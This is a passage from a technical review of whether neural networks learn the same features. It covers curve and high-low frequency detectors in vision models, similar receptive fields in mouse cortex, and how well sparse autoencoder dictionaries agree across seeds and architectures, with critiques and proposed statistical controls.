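Koepke and colleagues kept $k$, the number of nearest neighbours compared for each input, at 10 and enlarged the collection from 1,024 inputs to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When $k$ grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of inputs, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and that the neighbour agreement that survived calibration reflects only these broad categories. At a million inputs with $k=10$, better language models also no longer aligned better with vision models.

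At the largest size, the overlap expected by chance is less than one in a million, so even the score of 0.008 is more than ten thousand times the null baseline. This overlap would correctly count as significant in a permutation test, but more than 99% of the nearest neighbours differ between the two models.

The result is more encouraging for models of the same kind, because their agreement held up on the harder inputs. But this agreement is about which inputs are neighbours, and it doesn't establish that the models share any particular feature.

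Discriminating inputs can only separate explanations that someone has thought of. Two detectors that agree on every bear, rug and hairless dog may still differ in some third property. Artificial inputs can also be so unlike the training data that a neuron's response to them means little. Designing the test also requires knowing in some detail what at least one of the two neurons responds to.

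## Vision features characterised first and then looked for in other networks

Researchers studied in detail what two families of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to, and then looked for similar neurons in other networks. One family detects curves, and the other detects places where a fine pattern meets a coarse or blurred one.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The curve detectors are in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The arguments aren't specific to curves, so researchers can apply them to other features. They differ a lot in how well researchers can use them to distinguish an analogue from a correlate, though Olah and colleagues did not sort them this way.

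| Argument | What they did and found | Could it expose a correlate? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | They adjusted an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and reliably got a curve. | Partly |
| Dataset examples | The ImageNet pictures that excite the neuron most show curves in the expected orientation. Weaker activations go with flawed or slightly rotated curves. | No |
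| Synthetic examples | They drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neuron fired only near its own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. | Yes |
| Joint tuning | They rotated pictures that excite one detector. It gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started. | No |
| Implementation | They read a method of detecting curves off the incoming weights. | Yes |
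| Use | The later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. | Yes |
| Handwritten circuit | They set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. | Indirectly |

Dataset examples are weak evidence on their own because correlated properties occur together in the photographs. A fur detector and a dog detector, for example, would respond most strongly to nearly the same pictures. Joint tuning has a similar problem. It shows that the neurons in a family detect rotated versions of one thing, but not what that thing is. Rotating a photograph rotates everything in it, so neurons that detected the shading beside a curved edge would respond one after another in the same way as neurons that detected the edge itself.

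Feature visualisation depends less on the photographs, since the optimisation can produce fur without a dog. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, which is why Olah and colleagues say the method establishes a causal link. But the method shows only what makes the neuron fire most, and the visualisations of two different neurons can look alike to a person. Synthetic images are better because the researcher chooses their properties. Sharp corners are a good choice, since a corner is also a line that changes direction.

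The weights are the most direct evidence, because an analogue has to be built and used in the same way. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier, simpler curve detector to each later one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier ones detect short pieces of curve along the arc it responds to. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, and the pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. A neuron that detected shading would probably not have these weights.

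The handwritten circuit tests whether this explanation is complete. Olah and colleagues admit that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. If a circuit designed without that understanding behaves much like the original, those weights probably don't matter much.

Even together, the seven arguments do not rule out that something else occasionally makes a curve detector fire. They also cover neurons in only one network. Showing that a neuron in AlexNet is an analogue would require repeating at least the tests with synthetic images and the analysis of weights there.

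### The later articles on curves

Two later articles in *Distill*, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, expand on these arguments. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied how the ten curve neurons in mixed3b behave, mainly neuron 379. They asked whether it detects curves or "another stimulus correlated with curves". Many of the pictures that excite it most are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. To find out which part of a picture excited the neuron, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to neuron 379, then generated an image that would excite the same combination of earlier neurons. These images showed the curves in the clocks.

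Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated pictures, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels matched strong activations well, but these are rare, and the many weak activations were less clear. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy pictures, because the generated images revealed faint curves in many of the pictures that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. That may be right, but the generated images are weak evidence for it. They show what excites the neuron's inputs, many of which are earlier curve detectors, so they might contain curves even if the original picture had none.

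The drawn curves gave cleaner results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Angles excited the neuron when one of their sides lined up with part of its preferred curve, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Colour and brightness made little difference. But tiny differences in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations, so two neurons that are true analogues could easily respond differently to the same picture.

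*Curve Detectors* also contains a real example of a correlate. When tested with drawings, neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has unexplained responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples are photographs showing the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think of the neuron as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Dataset examples can't rule out a correlate by themselves, but they can suggest one that nobody had thought of.

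The second article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), is about the weights. It traces the curve neurons back to line and edge detectors, and uses the core ideas of the learned algorithm to build a network by hand. The handmade neurons respond to drawn curves approximately as the originals do over a range of radii and orientations.

The team had planned a third article, on comparing models, which would have been the most relevant of the three to universality, but it seems never to have appeared. The published evidence from this project consists mostly of examples. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 next to those from InceptionV1. Curve detectors in many models, including some trained on photographs of places, also slightly prefer short lines perpendicular to the curve. Nobody knows why, but one suggestion in *Curve Detectors* is that this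 is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. If so, the shared preference would be evidence that the networks build their curve detectors in similar ways.

InceptionV1's family of curve neurons also has gaps, with no neuron for some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors for these orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of the directions responded to curves in the missing orientations. The autoencoder also split a neuron that had seemed to detect curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. This double-curve feature shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder favour sparser solutions. She doesn't claim that these examples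 show a general pattern, but they include features that a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss.

### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors are unsurprising in a vision model, and neuroscientists already knew of similar cells in animals. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied a feature they had not expected. In mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, they found fifteen neurons that fire when spatial frequency is high on one side and low on the other. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image, so a fine mesh has a high spatial frequency and a blurred background has a low one.

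Schubert and colleagues characterised the neurons in three ways before turning to the weights. Feature visualisations always showed the contrast in frequency, even when the optimisation rewarded variety. The photographs that activated the neurons most strongly often had a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also fired for frequency changes without any object boundary, so they are not simply boundary detectors. Finally, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. They plotted the responses as tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activation changes with a property of the input. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

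The network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine smaller parts that already have a direction, as it does when it builds later curve detectors from earlier ones. Or it could combine parts that have no direction, with fine-texture detectors on one side and coarse-texture detectors on the other. The weights suggest the second. For neuron 110, most of the strong inputs from the previous layer either excite on the left and inhibit on the right, or do the opposite. The other detectors use the same two groups of inputs, arranged at different angles.

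To check that these groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a table of numbers with a few simple parts. Let $W_d(c,x)$ be the weight from earlier neuron $c$, at relative position $x$, to detector $d$. With two parts, the approximation is

$$W_d(c,x)\approx h_1(c)\,s_{d,1}(x)+h_2(c)\,s_{d,2}(x),\qquad h_1(c),\,h_2(c)\ge 0.$$

Each $h$ is a non-negative mixture of earlier neurons, and all the detectors share the same mixtures. Each $s$ is a map of where a mixture excites or inhibits a particular detector, so its values can be positive or negative.

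The feature visualisation of one mixture showed a generic fine texture, and the other showed a generic coarse texture. Schubert and colleagues then measured each mixture's response to artificial textures of a single frequency. The responses depended little on the angle of the texture, and one mixture responded more strongly to high frequencies while the other responded more strongly to low ones. The two maps for each detector were almost exact opposites, so wherever fine texture excited the detector, coarse texture inhibited it.

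They also found that eight of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from these detectors help to detect boundaries. These later neurons usually respond to a change in frequency across a line, regardless of which side has the high frequency. However, a later neuron may represent more than one feature. Gorton split one of these boundary detectors into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

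### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues then looked for the family in other networks, measuring each layer's depth as its number divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Depth of the detectors | Individual detectors shown | Two weight factors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | about 33% | yes | yes |
| AlexNet | about 29% | yes | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | about 29% | yes | yes |
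| InceptionV4 | about 33% | yes | no |
| InceptionV3 | not given | no | yes |
| AlexNet trained on places | not given | three candidates | no |

In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV4 these are single neurons, and each network has its own family covering the full circle of orientations. In the three further networks whose weights Schubert and colleagues factorised, they again found one mixture for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite maps. The agreement in depth is a little less impressive than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, and a shift of one layer would change its depth figure by more than ten percentage points.

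This evidence is much closer to the 2020 standard of proof than a correlation between neurons is, because it includes a careful characterisation of the feature and a comparison of weights. AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 also have quite different layouts from InceptionV1.

However, the article characterises the detectors carefully only in InceptionV1. For the other networks, it gives no tuning curves and identifies the detectors by how their visualisations look. It doesn't report how many neurons the team examined in each network, how many they accepted, or how often an unrelated neuron would have looked similar enough to be accepted. The article compares the weights of connections into the detectors, but not of those from the detectors to the boundary detectors in the next layer. It therefore matches one step of the circuit, whereas the standard requires several.

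The factorisation has a problem of its own, which is that it returns two parts because the researchers ask for two. Consider a simplified detector with four inputs:

| Earlier neuron | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| C | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| D | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Two parts reproduce this table exactly. One contains A and B and has the map (+1, −1), and the other contains C and D and has the map (−1, +1). Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern of opposites, but it would appear whether A and B responded to fine textures or to the colour orange. The second part is needed only because the method does not allow negative amounts in the mixtures. Any family of neurons that compares one side with the other will tend to give two parts with opposite maps, so neither the number of parts nor their symmetry is much evidence of universality.

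The more informative findings are that the parts respond to high and low frequencies largely regardless of angle, and that the same parts are used in detectors at every angle. Even so, the researchers chose the neurons because they responded most to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, so some of the inputs were bound to reflect that. But the result wasn't guaranteed, because the parts would have had a direction if the network had built its detectors from smaller high-low frequency detectors.

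Schubert and colleagues also raise the concern that InceptionV1's architecture may partly explain why the two parts came out so clearly. Between the two layers, the network passes activations through a small number of intermediate neurons, which already resembles the factorisation. This can't be the whole explanation, because they found similar parts in networks without this bottleneck.

A better control would begin by fitting the factorisation with one part, then two, three and so on, each time leaving out some of the weights and checking how well the fit predicts them. If two is the right number, the predictions should improve sharply from one part to two and then stop improving.

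They would also need a null baseline, which they could build by taking 999 random groups of neurons from the same layer, each as large as the real family and with weights of similar size, and running the two-part factorisation on each. The score would be the difference in preferred frequency between the two parts, measured with artificial textures so that nobody has to judge by eye. If the real family scored in the top 50 of the 1,000, it would pass at the 5% level. The random groups go through the same bottleneck and are also split into two parts, so neither of these constraints could explain a pass. Other families that compare two sides, such as colour-contrast detectors, would make a harder test.

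The researchers should pick the detectors in each network with one fixed rule based on tuning curves, and pick any comparison family with an equally strict rule, so that the selection doesn't guarantee the result. A pass in one network would be modest evidence. If each network had a 5% chance of passing by luck, four independent networks would all do so only about six times in a million ($0.05^4$). This requires no new theory, and the networks are small by current standards. Comparing the full pattern of weights between networks is harder and needs general methods for aligning them.

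### Two-part receptive fields in mice

Olah and colleagues suggested an even more demanding test. If artificial networks could predict a feature unknown in biology, and biologists then found it, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They mentioned that some neuroscientists considered high-low frequency detectors a candidate for such a feature.

Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported cells in mice that resemble these detectors. The primary visual cortex is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and a cell's receptive field is the part of the image that affects its activity. Ding and colleagues asked how much an image can change without reducing a cell's response.

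On the first day, they showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of cells with a microscope that detects calcium, which rises when a cell is active. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. Across 33,714 cells from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after correcting for noise in the recordings. They used this model to generate the image that should excite each cell most, and then 20 varied images that should also excite it strongly. The varied images $I_1,\dots,I_{20}$ minimise

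$$L=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and $d$ is the distance between two images in pixels. The first term penalises any image predicted to produce less than 85% of the best response. The second pushes the two most similar images apart, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. On a later day, the team showed the images to the same cells in the same mice.

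In many cells the receptive field had two parts. One part needed a particular pattern in a fixed position. The other responded to a texture, largely regardless of which piece of it appeared there. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance but don't report what share of cells have it. The cells lay on a continuum instead of forming separate types.

The model's images excited the real cells. In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, compared with a predicted 85%. Control images that were closer to the most exciting image in pixels produced weaker responses. Artificial controls produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and photographs produced 63%.

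Ding and colleagues also tested the two-part description in the animals. Images made from one fixed part and one texture part produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made from texture alone produced 31%. Hiding the texture part of the most exciting image reduced the response to 33%, and hiding the fixed part reduced it to 74%. Alternative models with two texture parts, or with the pattern and texture overlapping throughout the receptive field, fitted less well.

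Further analyses connect these cells with high-low frequency detectors. About 76% of cells preferred higher frequencies in the texture part than in the fixed part. The team also took outlines of birds from photographs, filled the bird and the background with striped patterns, and used the model to find the image that would most excite each cell. For 99.1% of cells, that image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Three of the four sets of images contained boundaries, so the 99.1% is less remarkable than it seems, but most simulated cells of the classical kinds preferred images without a boundary.

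The researchers never showed the mice these striped images. The frequency preferences come from the predictive model and from images generated with it, so the part of the study that most resembles Schubert and colleagues' finding has the least direct support from live animals. The effects in ordinary photographs were also weak. The median correlation between a cell's predicted response and the frequency in its texture part was 0.09, and −0.14 for the fixed part.

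### Whether the stimuli biased the result

Ding and colleagues used convolutional networks to design the images, so they could have found a feature of convolutional networks instead of a feature of mice. There are good reasons to think this isn't the main explanation. They trained the main part of the model on the recordings instead of taking it from an image classifier, so it didn't start with high-low frequency detectors. They also applied the same procedure to simulated, noisy versions of the classical cells, which respond to stripes of one orientation. The procedure recovered the known properties of these cells and did not make them look like two-part cells. Results were similar when they changed the random starting point, the model's architecture or the method of generating images, and recordings with electrodes gave similar measures of invariance.

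The live recordings are the most important check, since a mouse's cells would not be expected to respond to an artefact of the model. But they test only images chosen using the model, so they would miss a different image that might excite a cell just as strongly but that the model wrongly predicts to be ineffective. The procedure is therefore good evidence that the cells tolerate the changes it found, but weaker evidence that they tolerate no others. The varied images are also unusual. Only 0.006% of 41 million pieces of photographs had a predicted response as high, although those pieces looked similar to the varied images.

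### Whether the networks predicted it

The case for universality is stronger because *Zoom In* named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate well before the mouse study, and because Ding and colleagues started from a broad question about invariance and used a method that didn't assume a frequency boundary.

But the prediction was loose. Olah and colleagues didn't name a species, a brain area or a result that would have counted as failure, and they were passing on a suggestion by neuroscientists. It is also unclear how many other features of InceptionV1 people have looked for in animals without success. The two projects weren't entirely separate either, as *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, an author of the mouse study, for discussing its connections to neuroscience. That makes the discovery of the resemblance less independent, though it is no reason to doubt the recordings.

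Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016) had already proposed, in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, that cells in the same layers have asymmetric receptive fields, because the cells' preferred orientation depended on the frequency of the stripes. Asymmetric receptive fields are a different feature, and the combination of a fixed pattern with a movable texture seems to be new.

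A more serious problem is that the mouse cells may be correlates of the artificial detectors, not analogues. Ding and colleagues compare the two only in their discussion, where they say the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, and they report no measurements on an artificial classifier. InceptionV1 builds both sides of its detectors from general texture detectors, so both sides should tolerate some movement of the pattern. In the mouse cells, however, moving the pattern in the fixed part reduces the response.

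Ding and colleagues analysed 706 connected pairs of cells in an electron-microscope reconstruction of mouse cortex and found that cells tended to be more tolerant of changes than the cells that feed them. The average increase was 0.16 on their index, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This is evidence about how the cortex builds up invariance, but it doesn't show whether two-part cells get their input from separate detectors of high and low frequencies, as they do in InceptionV1.

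Two experiments would test the resemblance much more directly. The first, which needs no animals, is to generate the 20 varied images for each of the fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 and see whether one side stays fixed while the other varies. The second is to show live mice the artificial patterns that Schubert and colleagues used, changing the angle and the ratio of frequencies, and compare the tuning curves.

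## Separately trained sparse dictionaries and whether they agree

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are mostly single neurons, so researchers could look for them in other networks one neuron at a time. Many features, especially in language models, aren't single neurons. Researchers first have to find the directions that represent these features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as Gorton did for the missing curve detectors. They then compare two models by comparing their learned dictionaries of directions, but two dictionaries can differ even when they were learned from the same model.

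### Why polysemantic neurons hide shared features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A network trained from another seed might represent these four features in four different neurons, each of which also responds to three other kinds of text. Both networks would then have all four features, but no neuron in the second would closely match the original neuron. If the kinds of text are equally rare and don't overlap, and each neuron fires equally strongly for its own four, the best correlation is about 0.25.

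Bricken and colleagues give an example of why training produces such mixtures. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text comes in four equally common kinds, A to D, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise gives equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx0.69$. A neuron that fired for A and C would do just as well, so in this example the random seed could determine which features share a neuron.

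Another possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are present at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ of one layer into a long list of latents, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from those latents. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, latent $i$ has the activation

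$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b_d)+b_i\big),$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, $d_i$ is its decoder direction (with a length of 1), and $b_i$ and $b_d$ are constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each input.

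Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: citations at $(1,0)$, Korean text at $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and HTTP requests at $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, and all the constants are zero. A citation of strength 2 produces the activations $(2,0)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly $(2,0)$.

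The latents 3, 1 and 1 would also give $(2,0)$, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. But the penalty rules them out, since it would be $5\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. If a citation and Korean text occur together, each with a strength of 2, the activations are about $(1,\,1.73)$. The latents are then 1, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. The method therefore depends on features rarely occurring together.

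A second network might use the same three directions turned by 45 degrees. Its neurons, like the mixed fur and wheel neurons, would then match the first network's neurons poorly. But an SAE trained on the second network could still find three latents that fire on the same texts as the first three, and a researcher could match them by correlation.

### Activations and effects on the output

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two one-layer language models that differed only in their seeds. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of each model, then matched each latent in one to the latent in the other with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The comparison slightly favors the latents, since each had eight times as many candidates to match with. A rotated or shuffled baseline would have shown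 how much this helped.

They also compared the effects of matched latents on the model's output. A one-layer model has no later layers for a latent to act through, so they could calculate its effect on the score of every possible next token from the weights. These effects often agreed much less than the activations did. A pair of latents for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 between their activations but only 0.23 between their effects. Another pair had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their effects. Both latents in this second pair fire on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "pone.0082392" and predict the full stop that follows it. Each latent greatly raises the score of the full stop alone. The small effects on thousands of implausible tokens seem to be mostly noise, but they dominate the correlation.

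To reduce this noise, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a latent's activation at each position by its effect on the token that came next, and correlated these products between models. Pairs with similar activations usually had similar products, which they take as evidence that such latents help to predict the same tokens. Part of this agreement follows from the definition of the product, which is zero wherever the latent is inactive. Two latents that fire on the same tokens and generally promote the correct next token will have correlated products even if the sizes of their effects are unrelated. Ablating both latents and comparing how much each ablation worsened the prediction of each token would have been a better test, but they decided it would take too much computation.

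The paper acknowledges that identical architecture and data also make this an easy case. It notes that earlier work on other one-layer models had found neurons for some of the same things, such as text in capitals and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits).

Dictionaries can also disagree because they divide the same feature into different numbers of latents. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, while an SAE with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Suppose one dictionary has a single base64 latent, while the other has a latent that fires on 60% of the same tokens and a second that fires on the rest. If base64 is rare and the activations are either on or off, the best correlation is about $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$. Two dictionaries for the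 same model could give this score, even though there is no difference in what the model represents.

### Geometry compared with random pairings

Even if individual latents don't match exactly, their arrangement might still be similar. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests this by pairing each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlate best with it, then comparing the decoder directions of the two paired sets. The whole-layer scores used for the Platonic hypothesis measure whether two models place the same inputs in similar relations to one another. This test measures the same thing for latents, such as whether the latents for "king" and "queen", if close together in one model, have partners that are close together in the other.

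They used two scores that ignore rotations. SVCCA discards low-variance directions, then applies canonical correlation analysis. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. As a baseline, they paired the latents at random and recomputed both scores.

The best-known of their comparisons is between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models:

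| Score | Latents paired by activation | Latents paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

The scores were generally highest between middle layers, and the first layer of each model didn't match anything. Good activation matches didn't guarantee similar geometry. Some sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of about 0.03, so measuring SVCCA adds information that activation matching lacks.

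These results cover only a minority of the latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs without a shared keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, but a comparison of two Llama models kept only 7%, with an SVCCA score of 0.3. They acknowledge this and claim only that parts of the two spaces are similar.

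Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat, because it can match a latent for "Tuesday" with one for "liver". Even a pairing that got only the general topic right should do better. Lan and colleagues partly address this by shuffling the pairs within a topic. For 228 latents about time in two Pythia models, the correct pairing scored 0.59 and the shuffled pairings averaged 0.05. For emotions the scores were 0.83 and 0.15, though with only 24 latents. One topic, countries, failed the test. Its 21 latents in two Gemma models scored 0.39 when paired correctly and 0.17 when shuffled ($p=0.07$).

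The source of the shared geometry remains unclear. The models in each comparison use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the filter keeps pairs that respond to the same words. Two models that have learned which words are alike might therefore get a high score without building or using the latents in the same way. Lan and colleagues call their pairs "analogous features", but the pairs haven't met this report's conditions for analogues.

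### A Transformer and Mamba

Comparing models with different architectures is a harder test. Most language models are Transformers, which use attention heads. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information from one token to the next in a state of fixed size. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer Transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of similar size. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the activations after every layer of both models. They then found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens.

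They made two further comparisons to see how much of any disagreement was due to the architecture:

| What differs from the first Pythia dictionaries | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The SAE's seed only | 0.81 |
| The Pythia model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Mamba) | 0.74 |

The first row is the most useful for interpreting the others because both of its dictionaries describe the same activations of the same model. Even there, the average is 0.19 short of a perfect score, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only another 0.07. The true effect of the architecture could be somewhat larger, because Mamba's 24 layers offered twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12.

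Wang and colleagues also compared the two models' neurons and found almost no similarity. This supports their view that neurons are the wrong unit for such comparisons, but it isn't a null baseline for latents, because it doesn't show how high the average would be if one dictionary had been trained on, say, a model with random weights.

More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected the pairs and found that those with correlations near 1 were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a suffix or punctuation mark. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's ratings, based on the ten texts that activated each latent most, showed the same trend. A match between single-token latents is weak evidence of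 universality, because both models receive the token as input. Matches between complex latents would be more interesting, but a correlation of 0.6 could indicate either an analogue or a correlate.

Matched latents were also at similar relative depths, so a latent in layer 5 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 10 of Mamba.

Wang and colleagues then studied the induction circuit, which predicts B when A reappears in a text where B followed A earlier. In a Transformer, a head that attends to the previous word copies information about A to the position of B, where the induction head later finds it. To find the corresponding steps in Mamba, they used path patching, replacing the activations along one path through the network with those from an altered text and measuring how much the score for B fell. The state in layer 17 mattered most. A step that mixes neighbouring tokens first combined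 the information about A and B, which then entered this state at the token after B.

At a suitable level of description, both models use the same algorithm, because they store A and B together and retrieve B when A returns. The details differ, since Mamba stores the information one token later than necessary, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. This is evidence for weak universality. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how similar the circuits are, and an attention head and Mamba's state have no matching weights to compare. They also patched the states of whole layers rather than individual latents, so the experiment doesn't show that the matched latents are the parts of these circuits.

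### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the SAE's seed.

They could compare directions instead of correlating activations because both dictionaries describe the same layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They paired latents one-to-one, as in neuron matching, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both sets of pairs and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this condition. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

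Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The matching rule doesn't seem to be the cause, because letting several latents match the same counterpart gave almost the same results.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful too. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, which scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words.

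Earlier work had reported better agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed, based on two seeds at three layers. Paulo and Belrose cite GPT-2 results in which SAEs shared over 90% of their latents, and note that those SAEs were smaller than their own and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. In their own tests on GPT-2, SAEs with the L1 penalty also agreed better than TopK ones. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents.

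### The latents that don't come back

With only a few seeds, it is hard to tell whether a latent is unreliable or failed to reappear by chance. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same billion tokens and the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

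About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than the 42% for Pythia. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model, a different part of the network and a dictionary half the size.

The unstable latents mattered little. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately deleted four times as many unstable ones, which more than made up for the stable latents firing about two and a half times as often. Deleting the unstable latents still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions,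 compared with 11% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. If a layer represents many features as directions within one plane, two dictionaries could both cover the plane well but place their latents at different angles within it. Their individual latents wouldn't match, even though they cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

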